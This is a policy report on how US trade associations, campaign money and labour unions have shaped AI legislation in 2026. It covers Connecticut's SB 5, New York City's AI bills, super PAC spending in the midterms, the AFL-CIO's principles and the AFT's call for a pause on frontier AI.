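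State associations, such as the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), represent local employers. SHRM, the human resources association, differs from all of these because its nearly 340,000 members are individual professionals. Start-ups have no dominant representative. The advocacy group Engine publishes research on what regulation costs them, but some founders have lobbied for AI bills.

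Several of these groups stated positions on Connecticut's SB 5, a 2026 bill that deals mostly with chatbots, hiring software and social media but also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

| Body | What it accepts | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Rules for clearly defined high-risk uses; protection for good-faith whistleblowers | Approval before release, private lawsuits, bounties for whistleblowers |
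| CCIA | Appropriate disclosures; data protection for minors | Broad definitions and detailed technical mandates |
| NetChoice | Public training and research programmes | Nearly all of SB 5's binding rules |
| CTA | National rules based on risk, with duties on whoever controls the system | New state laws on models before California's and New York's have a record |
| CBIA | Workforce training; a scheme for testing products under lighter rules | New liability for employers that use hiring software |
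| SHRM | Oversight of higher-risk uses; a consistent national approach | Nothing specific in its June 2026 statement |

SHRM made that statement in response to the draft Great American AI Act and a second federal proposal, the Sectoral AI Governance Act. It welcomed both, praised their retraining funding and called for a "workplace-centered approach". It did not comment on audits or catastrophic risk.

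### The Chamber's testimony in New York City

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. In written testimony for the U.S. Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026) asked the Council to limit its rules to clearly defined high-risk uses and to consider whether it needed the bills now that the state had enacted the RAISE Act.

The RAISE Act overlaps with only part of the package. It requires incident reports, so the Chamber had a reasonable case against a separate city rule on incidents. But it does not regulate customer service chatbots, AI advertisements or deepfakes, which other bills in the package covered. It takes effect only in January 2027, so there was no evidence yet of how well it worked.

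The Chamber made a stronger case against Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz argued that the bill did not adequately separate risky systems from ordinary ones, so a shop's scheduling assistant might need the same clearance as a frontier model. The Chamber proposed risk assessments and documentation instead of approval. It supported emergency planning by the city and protection for employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith, which is wider protection than California's SB 53 provides.

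The Chamber has asked for narrow rules but has not backed one, which makes its request less persuasive. In 2024 it asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which applied only to very large models.

### The main objections and the replies

Trade associations most often complain that definitions are vague. In its March testimony, CCIA argued that SB 5's terms, including "foundation model" and "frontier developer", could cover customer service chat, productivity software and educational platforms. This objection is weak against frontier rules that use a compute threshold, because a company can count the operations it used. By May, SB 5 had a threshold of 10^26 operations, and even CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) described the whistleblower section as "narrowly targeted" at a few advanced developers. CBIA says it worked with lawmakers to limit that section, so CCIA's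 criticism may have been fairer in March.

NetChoice (2026) attacked the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to serious harm. It argued that somebody could always foresee the misuse of a powerful technology, so almost any capable model might meet the definition. The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. Adding a minimum probability would hardly make the law clearer, since nobody can calculate the odds that a particular model will help someone build a weapon.

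The objection about vagueness is stronger against chatbot rules, which have no numerical threshold to settle doubtful cases. SB 5 restricts "manipulative" techniques in AI companions, and NetChoice pointed out that an assistant that responds with empathy could be accused of building an emotional bond. CBIA had a similar worry about customer service tools.

The Chamber and TechNet also object that enforcement could begin before any standards exist, the Chamber in response to several New York City bills and TechNet in response to the Illinois audits. Legislators can address this by staggering the duties. A company needs no outside standard to publish its own safety plan or report an accident, so those duties can start immediately and audits can start later. Illinois delayed its audits in this way. SB 5's provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster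 (2026).

Between them, the associations object to both precise and flexible rules. Waiting for detailed standards carries its own risk, because detailed rules can lock in old technology. CCIA gave a good example. If legislators had written prescriptive rules on two-factor authentication some years ago, the rules might have blocked passkeys, a more secure replacement. Requiring "reasonable measures" instead would avoid that problem, but NetChoice called that phrase in SB 5 unconstitutionally vague.

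One option is a safe harbour, which protects companies from penalties if they meet an approved standard. CCIA wanted any safe harbour to include predictable approval times and protection from later second-guessing. SB 5 created a pilot scheme in which independent organisations verify AI models, but the state cannot consider the results in enforcement actions. CBIA complained that this left companies with little reason to take part. Some business groups, then, would accept outside verification if it reduced companies' liability. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for less in return, since neither company's June proposal would give developers blanket immunity.

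The New York City package combined civil penalties, private suits, payments to whistleblowers, regulatory enforcement and possible criminal penalties. The Chamber argued that this overlap would encourage speculative litigation without necessarily making anyone safer. Supporters of private suits can reply that an attorney general has limited staff and may decline to pursue a powerful company.

Legislators have largely accepted industry's objections to private lawsuits. In Connecticut, the attorney general enforces most of SB 5, although minors can sue over AI companions. Colorado's SB26-189, which covers automated decisions, creates no new right to sue and usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

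Associations also say that existing law already covers AI. Consumer protection law does apply to a company that lies about its product, and discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects an applicant. But these laws mostly work after somebody has suffered harm, and they do not require a developer to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe. CBIA's version of the argument is stronger, because Connecticut already protected employees who raised public safety concerns. SB 5 mainly added an anonymous reporting channel and oversight by company leaders.

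CCIA extended the argument to jobs, telling Connecticut legislators that banks hired more tellers for decades after cash machines arrived and that automation often changes work without replacing workers. This is an argument against rules on workplace automation and has no bearing on whether a frontier developer should undergo an audit.

The cost to small firms appears in nearly every letter. NetChoice argued that Connecticut start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers for fifty state regimes. The Chamber cited its own research showing that most small businesses in New York worry about complying with differing state laws on AI and privacy, a finding that measures worry rather than the cost of compliance.

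Frontier laws impose little on these firms directly, because few of them could afford to train a model above the threshold. Laws on hiring software and chatbots do reach them, and the objection to those laws is sound. Monitoring conversations for signs of self-harm, as SB 5 requires of some chatbot operators, costs a small company much more per customer than a large one. CCIA acknowledged this when it said that the cost of redesign and testing would favour larger companies. It opposed the bill even though its members include companies that could gain from that advantage. Its opposition does not fit Stigler's prediction that established firms will seek rules their smaller rivals cannot afford.

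Some small firms disagree with the associations. In 2025, 18 small business owners asked the speaker of Connecticut's House for a vote on SB 2, an earlier AI bill. They warned that the state was falling behind Massachusetts and New York, the Hartford Business Journal reported.

A more technical objection is that binding rules could harm open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies, so a duty to keep control of a model could amount to a ban on publishing it. This would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models and adapt open ones instead, along with their investors. The objection applies to shutdown requirements, and for this reason a California committee exempted copies outside the developer's control from the one in SB 1047. It applies much less to safety plans and incident reports, which an open developer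 can produce as easily as a closed one. Supporters of stricter rules add that a developer cannot withdraw published weights if it later finds a danger, so testing before release matters more for an open model.

Investors in particular warn that regulation would help China. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the investor-funded campaign group Leading the Future, said the group wanted a national framework that would help the United States win the race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A pause in training, as Senator Sanders proposes, would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up unless China agreed to pause too, but publishing a safety plan takes a few employees and delays nothing. Some safety duties, such as securing model weights against theft, should even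 help preserve an American lead.

### Connecticut's SB 5

CCIA's opposition to SB 5 in March had little visible effect on the bill's progress. The committee approved a revised version twelve days after the hearing. In late April, as the bill moved through the House, CTA (2026) asked for amendments and suggested that Connecticut first see how California's and New York's laws worked. On 1 May the bill cleared the legislature, 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026).

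On 6 May NetChoice wrote to Governor Ned Lamont to ask for a veto, and reminded him that his administration had criticised state-by-state regulation the year before. Lamont signed the bill on 27 May.

The request was realistic, because earlier opposition had worked. In 2024, after the Senate passed that year's AI bill, the U.S. Chamber urged the House speaker to allow more time for review. The bill then stalled in the House, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House*, and Lamont made it known that he would have vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that a veto threat also stopped the 2025 bill.

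By 2026 the governor's office had helped to write the bill, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026). The new text dealt with particular uses of AI instead of taking the broad approach Lamont had resisted. With no federal framework in place, NetChoice told Lamont to wait for one, but he said the state could no longer wait. Legislators might have overridden a veto anyway, since the bill passed both chambers with more than the two-thirds vote that Connecticut requires for an override.

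CBIA asked for changes to the bill and did better than CCIA, which asked the committee to pause it, and NetChoice, which asked the governor to veto it. There is no sign that either of those groups gained a concession. By its own account, CBIA worked with legislators to confine the whistleblower duties to frontier developers, and the final text capped the civil penalties and ruled out private suits under the whistleblower section. CBIA also claimed credit for limits on what employers must disclose about hiring software. It had an incentive to exaggerate its influence to its members, but the concessions are in the law.

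NetChoice can still challenge SB 5 in court, and it has won permanent injunctions against online age-check laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio. But its free-speech arguments against SB 5 concern the social media section, including a health warning that must fill 75 per cent of the screen for 30 seconds. Its specific complaint about the frontier section was the vague definition of catastrophic risk, which would be a narrower basis for a lawsuit. CCIA (2026) also continued to ask for vetoes, writing to New York's Governor Hochul on 1 July about a bill on chatbot features for minors.

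### Where industries part company

Businesses disagree most about who should be responsible when an AI product causes harm. Suppose a manufacturer buys hiring software from a start-up, which built it on a frontier developer's model, and the software unfairly rejects older applicants. Under SB 5, the manufacturer cannot use the software as a defence against a discrimination claim. It would want to recover its losses from the start-up, which might blame the underlying model.

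The frontier developer would reply that it never saw the hiring tool. CTA made this argument for model builders in general, saying that companies that build foundational technologies "often lack visibility into downstream uses" and that duties should follow actual control. On that principle, the manufacturer and the start-up would carry most of the responsibility for a hiring decision.

NetChoice warned that under Connecticut's SB 5 a company could not rely on a tool's validation and audits as evidence of good faith, and might go back to human screening, which has its own biases. CBIA objected to the same clause. SB 5 gives employers some relief by letting them contract with the software's developer to supply the required notices to workers and applicants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). A large employer could probably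 negotiate such a contract, but a small one might have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

A start-up that builds products on a frontier model has mixed interests. It benefits as a customer if the frontier developer must disclose more about its model's limits, but as a seller it owes its own customers information and may have to compensate them. If it fine-tunes a model itself, some laws may treat it as a developer too. This may explain why some start-ups supported SB 1047, while investors in start-ups opposed it.

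Ordinary business users have little direct reason to oppose frontier AI laws, which place duties on developers. Yet groups for fuel retailers and land title insurers opposed SB 1047. CBIA gave one reason for such opposition in Connecticut, saying that whistleblower rules for frontier developers could set a precedent for other industries. Businesses may also expect developers to pass on compliance costs, although an audit would add very little to the price of a service with millions of customers.

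Film studios, record labels, publishers and news organisations have a different dispute with AI developers. They want developers to disclose which works they used in training and to pay for them. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney over this in 2025. Safety audits would do little for these companies, but the wording of a federal bill could matter a great deal. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. A studio could therefore use AI tools, share the Chamber's dislike of private lawsuits over chatbots, and still fight a federal bill that most of the technology industry wanted.

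### Campaign money

Investors and AI companies also try to influence who writes the laws. In the United States they mostly do this through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s can run advertisements about issues, and give money to super PACs, without naming their own donors.

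The largest pro-industry network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It favours a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network's finances, the main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, backs candidates who favour data centres. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have together given $25 million.

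Public First Action is a non-profit that supports stricter AI oversight and has ties to three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic.

| Network | Source of the figure | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
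| Leading the Future, main committee, to December 2025 | FEC filing | $50.3 million | $11.0 million |
| Leading the Future, main committee, to March 2026 | FEC data | $75.5 million | $24.4 million |
| Leading the Future, whole network, latest total | FEC data | $80.8 million | $37.3 million directly for or against candidates |
| Public First, whole network | The group's own figures | $80 million by September | More than $63 million on the midterms |

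The first row comes from the year-end report that Leading the Future (2026) filed with the FEC, and the second from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The amounts in the filings are much lower than the total the network advertised. By April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference is probably money for its own non-profit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Some of it may have been pledged but not yet given, since Brockman later withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million.

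Public First's finances are harder to check because its main fundraising body does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed its own gifts, but that leaves about half of the September total unexplained.

Meta mostly kept its money separate and reserved it for state races. By one June count, its committees had spent only $1.9 million of the $65 million the company had announced.

### Races and results

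Both networks concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and advertising can have more effect. They spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised a few days before the election in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

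The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for a Manhattan seat in the U.S. House. Think Big spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Bores blamed the industry's money, but more AI money was spent for him than against him, so his defeat is weak evidence that the industry's spending can decide an election. It could still frighten legislators who would not have such backing.

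Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew his second gift after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. These rates, about 85 and 59 per cent, are weak evidence of which side's money was more effective, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED article summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

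Its worst loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Graham's defeat was part of a national swing to the Democrats, so it is hard to separate a backlash against AI from a backlash against the governing party, though two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

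Public First helped elect two politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, but several Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group on the same side of the debate, spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, who both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

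Winning candidates do not always take the positions their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. It also spent $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for federal guardrails. Its support for Jay Obernolte has had mixed value for its donors. The group backed him in his June primary, before he published federal bills that would displace state rules on AI development but also require audits.

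Leading the Future needs fewer allies than Public First does. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block or dilute a law therefore has to persuade only 41 senators.

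## Union positions: from workplace rules to catastrophic risk

American unions have mostly asked for rules on how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions representing nearly 15 million workers, has published principles, adopted resolutions and announced a bill, but its published demands do not deal with catastrophic risk. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of its largest members, has gone further. On 1 December 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe. The AFT also runs a training academy that AI companies pay for, and critics doubt that it can press for strict rules on its funders.

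### The AFL-CIO's principles

The AFL-CIO published its principles on 15 October 2025 as part of its Workers First Initiative on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has eight priorities: collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright, job training, workers' voice in research, transparency and accountability, government procurement, and civil rights and democracy. Most of the demands concern how AI is deployed, but a few would bind the companies that build the models.

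| Demand | Who would have to act | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain over new technology and give notice of job losses | Employers | Covers only its own staff |
| Have a human review automated decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal, and let workers appeal | Employers | None directly |
| Test AI systems before and during use | Not stated, but the demand appears among the rules for employers | Depends on who the law made responsible |
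| Include workers and unions in AI research | Bodies that spend public research money | Small, since private money pays for most frontier training |
| Get consent and pay for creative works used in training | Developers | Limits what it can train on |
| Pay penalties for harm to workers or the public | AI companies and employers | Payment after the harm |
| Protect workers who report harms and misuses of AI | Employers, including developers | Covers all its staff |
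| Buy only safe AI systems with public money | Government agencies | A condition of selling to government |

Only the copyright demand would directly restrict how a company trains a model. The federation's members include actors, writers and musicians, whose income depends on what developers may copy.

The AFL-CIO's demand for testing is aimed at workplace dangers, such as stress, injuries and systems that push people to work unsafely fast. A warehouse, for example, might test whether its scheduling software leaves enough time for breaks. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish how they assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A law could require both, but the AFL-CIO has asked only for workplace testing.

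Liability could cover catastrophes. The federation wants AI companies to face significant financial penalties when their systems harm workers or the public, and "the public" would presumably include the victims of a catastrophe. But liability applies only after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it has. If a model contributed to an attack that cost $200 billion and its developer had $50 billion in assets, the victims would recover at most a quarter of their losses, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent the attack. This is the usual argument for adding safety duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The main such duty in the federation's principles is the testing demand, which is not aimed at catastrophes.

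The whistleblower demand is the most useful to staff at frontier laboratories. It would protect any worker who reports harms or misuses of AI, while SB 53 covers only risk staff. It would also protect an engineer on a training team who reported a dangerous internal model, if the law counted such a model as a harm.

The federation does not ask for published safety frameworks, incident reports to the government, outside audits, protection of model weights or a power to stop a model. It also does not mention weapons or loss of control. A lobbyist could use the principles to take a clear position on the whistleblower section of a frontier bill, but not on the audit section.

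The principles have had some influence in Washington. In April 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked President Trump to follow them. According to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*, the two lawmakers stressed collective bargaining, transparency about AI at work, and training. Legislators who look to the AFL-CIO for a labour position on AI will therefore find one focused on the workplace.

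### The convention, the states and a bill without a text

The federation's June 2026 convention spread AI across at least six resolutions. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, from a regional labour body, shows where each demand went:

- the resolution on jobs and industry calls for bargaining over technological change, limits on surveillance, and protection for workers whom AI would replace;
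- the resolution on affordability calls for AI and technology safeguards in public education;
- the resolution on health and safety calls for AI that supports professional judgment instead of replacing it;
- the resolution on international affairs calls for global worker-centred standards and a challenge to technology monopolies;
- the resolution on veterans calls for human oversight of automation in the Department of Veterans Affairs.

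The sixth, on the labour movement in general, asks only that AI benefit workers rather than corporations.

The federation's health and safety resolution, which also covers subjects such as heat illness, silica dust and violence at work, uses the phrase "AI safety guardrails". The federation was asking for AI that does not injure people on the job, though readers who know the phrase from debates about frontier models could easily misread it.

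The convention also "easily passed" a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Its leaders rejected a moratorium, supported by Senator Bernie Sanders, on data centre construction.

Most of the federation's legislative effort has gone to the states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the federation launched a national task force in July 2025 to work with state lawmakers, after the Senate killed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, told Semafor after the convention that local labour councils were bringing members to their legislatures, as they had in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York. She called the states "where the game is" because little was happening in Washington. Lauren McFerran, who runs the AFL-CIO Tech Institute,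 the federation's technology policy arm, gave NOTUS a similar reason for the focus on states in *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI*.

Illinois and New York have also passed frontier safety laws, but Shuler was describing a campaign on worker protections. There is no sign that the federation treated RAISE or SB 315 as part of that campaign.

In October, days before the midterm elections, the federation said it was also writing its own federal AI bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*. As of early December, the AFL-CIO does not appear to have published the bill's text or a summary, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it includes duties on developers.

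The best available clue to the contents of the federation's bill is a series of policy briefs that the Tech Institute is producing with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and two other groups. The first dealt with unemployment insurance and the safety net. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November, recommends passing the PRO Act, a stalled bill that would make it easier to form a union. If the federation's bill follows the briefs, it will place duties on employers and spend public money on workers who lose their jobs, but impose few obligations on developers as such. The series is unfinished, though, and a later brief could cover other topics.

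The timing makes sense whatever the bill contains. Shuler said at the National Press Club in the spring that legislation had potential but that "no one has the will" (*AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and a bill drafted in the autumn can be ready for the new committee chairs.

### How the AFT came to ask for a pause

The AFT represents 1.8 million people, mostly teachers and school staff, but also university employees, nurses and public servants. Weingarten started working on AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, focusing at first on its effects on classrooms.

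On 8 July 2025 the AFT launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. The academy gives AFT members free training. It aims to train 400,000 educators and has a five-year budget of $23 million, of which Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026).

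The AFT made its first commitment on frontier development eight months later, and it drew far less attention than those that followed. On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 33 principles that a coalition of religious, conservative and progressive organisations had agreed in New Orleans. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They also opposed systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and asked for review before anyone builds highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. The AFT endorsed the declaration, and Weingarten also signed as an individual. Hardin (2026) lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the other endorsers in *This is What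 it Means to be Pro-Human*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement.

Signing a list of 33 principles is a weak commitment, because an organisation may care about five of them and accept the rest. The AFT's statements over the next few months suggest that it cared about only some of them.

In a speech on 27 May, Weingarten called for no screens up to second grade, when children are about eight, according to the AFT's *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*. She also called for an end to elementary pupils using AI directly and a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. She wanted a "gold standard" for the safety and privacy of AI in schools, a tax on large technology companies, and research on the effects of AI that the industry did not fund. She said she was not calling for "a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire". She was tough on companies as suppliers to schools but made no demands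 about how they train their models.

The AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a broader resolution adopted on 18 July, covers democracy, the environment, work, children and inequality. It commits the union to seek bargaining rights over every stage of buying and using AI, a right for workers to refuse unsafe or untested systems, and enforceable limits on the energy and water that AI infrastructure uses. The AFT also decided to press for any supplier that fails its gold standard to be banned from schools.

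The resolution promises to seek regulation and human accountability "in the development and use" of AI, which is the closest it comes to frontier safety. It does not mention superintelligence, self-improvement or a pause, although the union had endorsed principles on the first two in March. Drafting almost certainly finished before most people had heard of the OpenAI break-in, which became public that month.

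Weingarten's language changed over about two weeks in September. On 9 September she and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, presented an agreement that applied the new standard to the company's school products. On 15 September she appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute gathered nearly 300 people there to hear speakers as far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). That day the AFT also asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the financial risks of the AI industry's borrowing, which it thought might endanger members' pensions.

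Five days later she wrote in a column, *AI safety must be the priority* (AFT, 2026), that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction (quoted in VitalLaw, *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*). No earlier AFT statement had put extinction at the centre of its case for regulation.

In December, Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until safeguards were enforceable and independently verified. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, which she defined as AI systems independently modifying and improving their own capabilities in ways that could outrun human control. She said neither demand meant abandoning AI.

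Both demands leave important details open. Weingarten did not set a compute threshold or say who would decide which systems posed a potentially catastrophic risk. If a regulator had to find evidence of danger in a particular model, her pause might stop one model in a year. It would resemble the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, though those require imminent risk, which is a higher bar. If every model above a certain size were presumed to pose a potentially catastrophic risk until its developer proved otherwise, her pause would resemble the one in Sanders and Casar's bill and stop all frontier training at once.

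The scope of the ban on self-improvement depends heavily on the meaning of "independently". A laboratory might let a model propose changes to the next model's training and have engineers approve each one. A narrow reading would allow this because people are still involved, so a company could comply by adding a signature to a process that nobody really checks. A wide reading would prohibit much of the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. Sanders and Casar's bill has a similar problem because it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

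Even so, Weingarten is asking for more than the companies that fund her academy are. Anthropic's Amodei wants a waiting period between models but rejects a general pause, and OpenAI's June blueprint gave the government no power to block a model.

It is less clear how far the union itself has adopted this position. Weingarten called for a pause in her own name as president, and the July resolution does not mention one. The resolution's support for regulating AI development is broad enough to include a pause, but an AFT lobbyist could not point to a vote on one.

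### Money and standards from the regulated

Weingarten's critics say that the AFT cannot credibly regulate companies that pay for its academy. The World Socialist Web Site, the news outlet of a Trotskyist organisation generally hostile to union leaders, makes this charge in the most detail. It described the terms of the Microsoft agreement in detail, and its politics do not change those terms.

Under the agreement, Microsoft may not train its AI models on data from students and teachers. But the World Socialist Web Site reported that the definitions exclude general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration and cloud computing, including Copilot, Teams and Microsoft 365. If that is right, a teacher who pasted a pupil's essay into Copilot would get no protection under the agreement, though a school's own contract or state privacy law might still apply. Districts get the protections only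 if they ask for them, the academy is the only party on the schools' side, and the agreement lapses after two years. The site also complained that the AFT's members did not vote on the agreement, and that its bans on using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students bind teachers, not Microsoft.

Weingarten has responded to the criticism by saying that the union approached the companies about the academy: "We went to them, they didn't come to us." She also wrote in December that wanting a pause did not mean refusing to work with companies that would accept "real, binding safeguards", and that the AFT already required binding, independently verified commitments from companies that serve schools.

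The second answer is somewhat overstated. The AFT can refuse to recommend a product, but it cannot require anything of a company that doesn't sign unless districts or legislators adopt its standard, as requested in the July resolution. A two-year agreement with one supplier is closer to the voluntary commitments that Weingarten calls inadequate for frontier developers.

The amounts are small for a union of this size. The academy's budget is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 per member, so the AFT could survive without the money, although the academy might not. The funding hasn't kept the union quiet either. Since the academy opened, the AFT has asked for a tax on technology companies, a Treasury inquiry into the AI industry's finances and a pause that would stop its funders' most advanced work.

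A critic could fairly object that the demands place no burden on the companies until Congress acts, while the agreement with Microsoft is in force and requires little. But one contract is weak evidence of the union's position on frontier law.

The union's position is weakest on research. The July resolution calls for an independent research consortium with no industry funding, but it also promotes the academy as a source of research and best practice. The academy is funded entirely by companies whose products teachers would be learning to use. The AFT could remove the contradiction by limiting the academy to training, or by paying for its research from dues.

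### Where other unions stand

Few other unions have taken a position on development rules. The table lists what the larger ones have done, including their support for the state bills.

| Union | Main concern about AI | Record on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| AFT | Schools, professional judgment, jobs | Endorsed the March declaration; its president wants a pause and a ban on recursive self-improvement |
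| SAG-AFTRA | Digital replicas and training on performers' work | Supported California's SB 1047; endorsed the March declaration |
| Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | Workers' rights where employers use AI | Supported SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| AFL-CIO | Bargaining, surveillance, job losses | None in its own name; its Tech Institute endorsed the March declaration |
| United Auto Workers | Workers' share of the profits from automation | No known position |
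| National Nurses United | Deskilling and replacement of nurses | No known position |
| Communications Workers of America | Workers' rights where employers use AI | No known position |

United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain joined Bernie Sanders and other union leaders at a press conference in April 2026. He said that a few billionaires wanted all the profits and that the working class had to get its "fair share", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The National Education Association, a large teachers' union led by Becky Pringle, also took part, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. National Nurses United president Jamie Brown told the AFL-CIO convention in June that billionaires had every interest in "de-skilling and replacing us".

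In June 2025, the Auto Workers and National Nurses United were among the unions that signed an AFL-CIO letter to the Senate opposing the proposed ban on state AI laws (AFL-CIO, 2025). The unions wanted to protect state rules on hiring software and surveillance, but they also helped protect states' power to regulate frontier developers. Had the ban passed, California could probably not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September.

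The Communications Workers signed an April 2026 letter to Congress alongside the AFL-CIO, the AFT, SEIU and AFSCME. The signatories wanted federal law to focus on workers' rights and set minimum standards that states could exceed. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) also lists several groups better known for their work on frontier safety, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. The Future of Life Institute added its name in May.

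The safety groups did not get the same support in return. On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits of AI models, and a federal floor. No union signed the letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Four of the signatories had signed the unions' letter in the spring: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. This does not prove that unions objected, since the organisers may not have asked them and the request for a federal floor matches what unions wanted in April.

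Sanders and Casar also publicised no union support for their ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentioned AI company employees and outside experts. Sanders had shared a platform with four union presidents in April, so he had easy access to them. A union with members in data centre construction would have had an obvious reason not to support a bill that pauses frontier development, but the teachers' unions had no such reason, and the AFT's president asked for something similar ten weeks later.

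### Why catastrophic risk came late

Members' priorities are the simplest explanation. The AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers and published the results in April 2026. About half said their employers were already using AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reported three results on possible rules:

- 95 per cent said that a human, not a machine, should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay;
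- 94 per cent said employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them;
- 92 per cent wanted transparency.

Only 7 per cent said that their employer had disclosed such monitoring.

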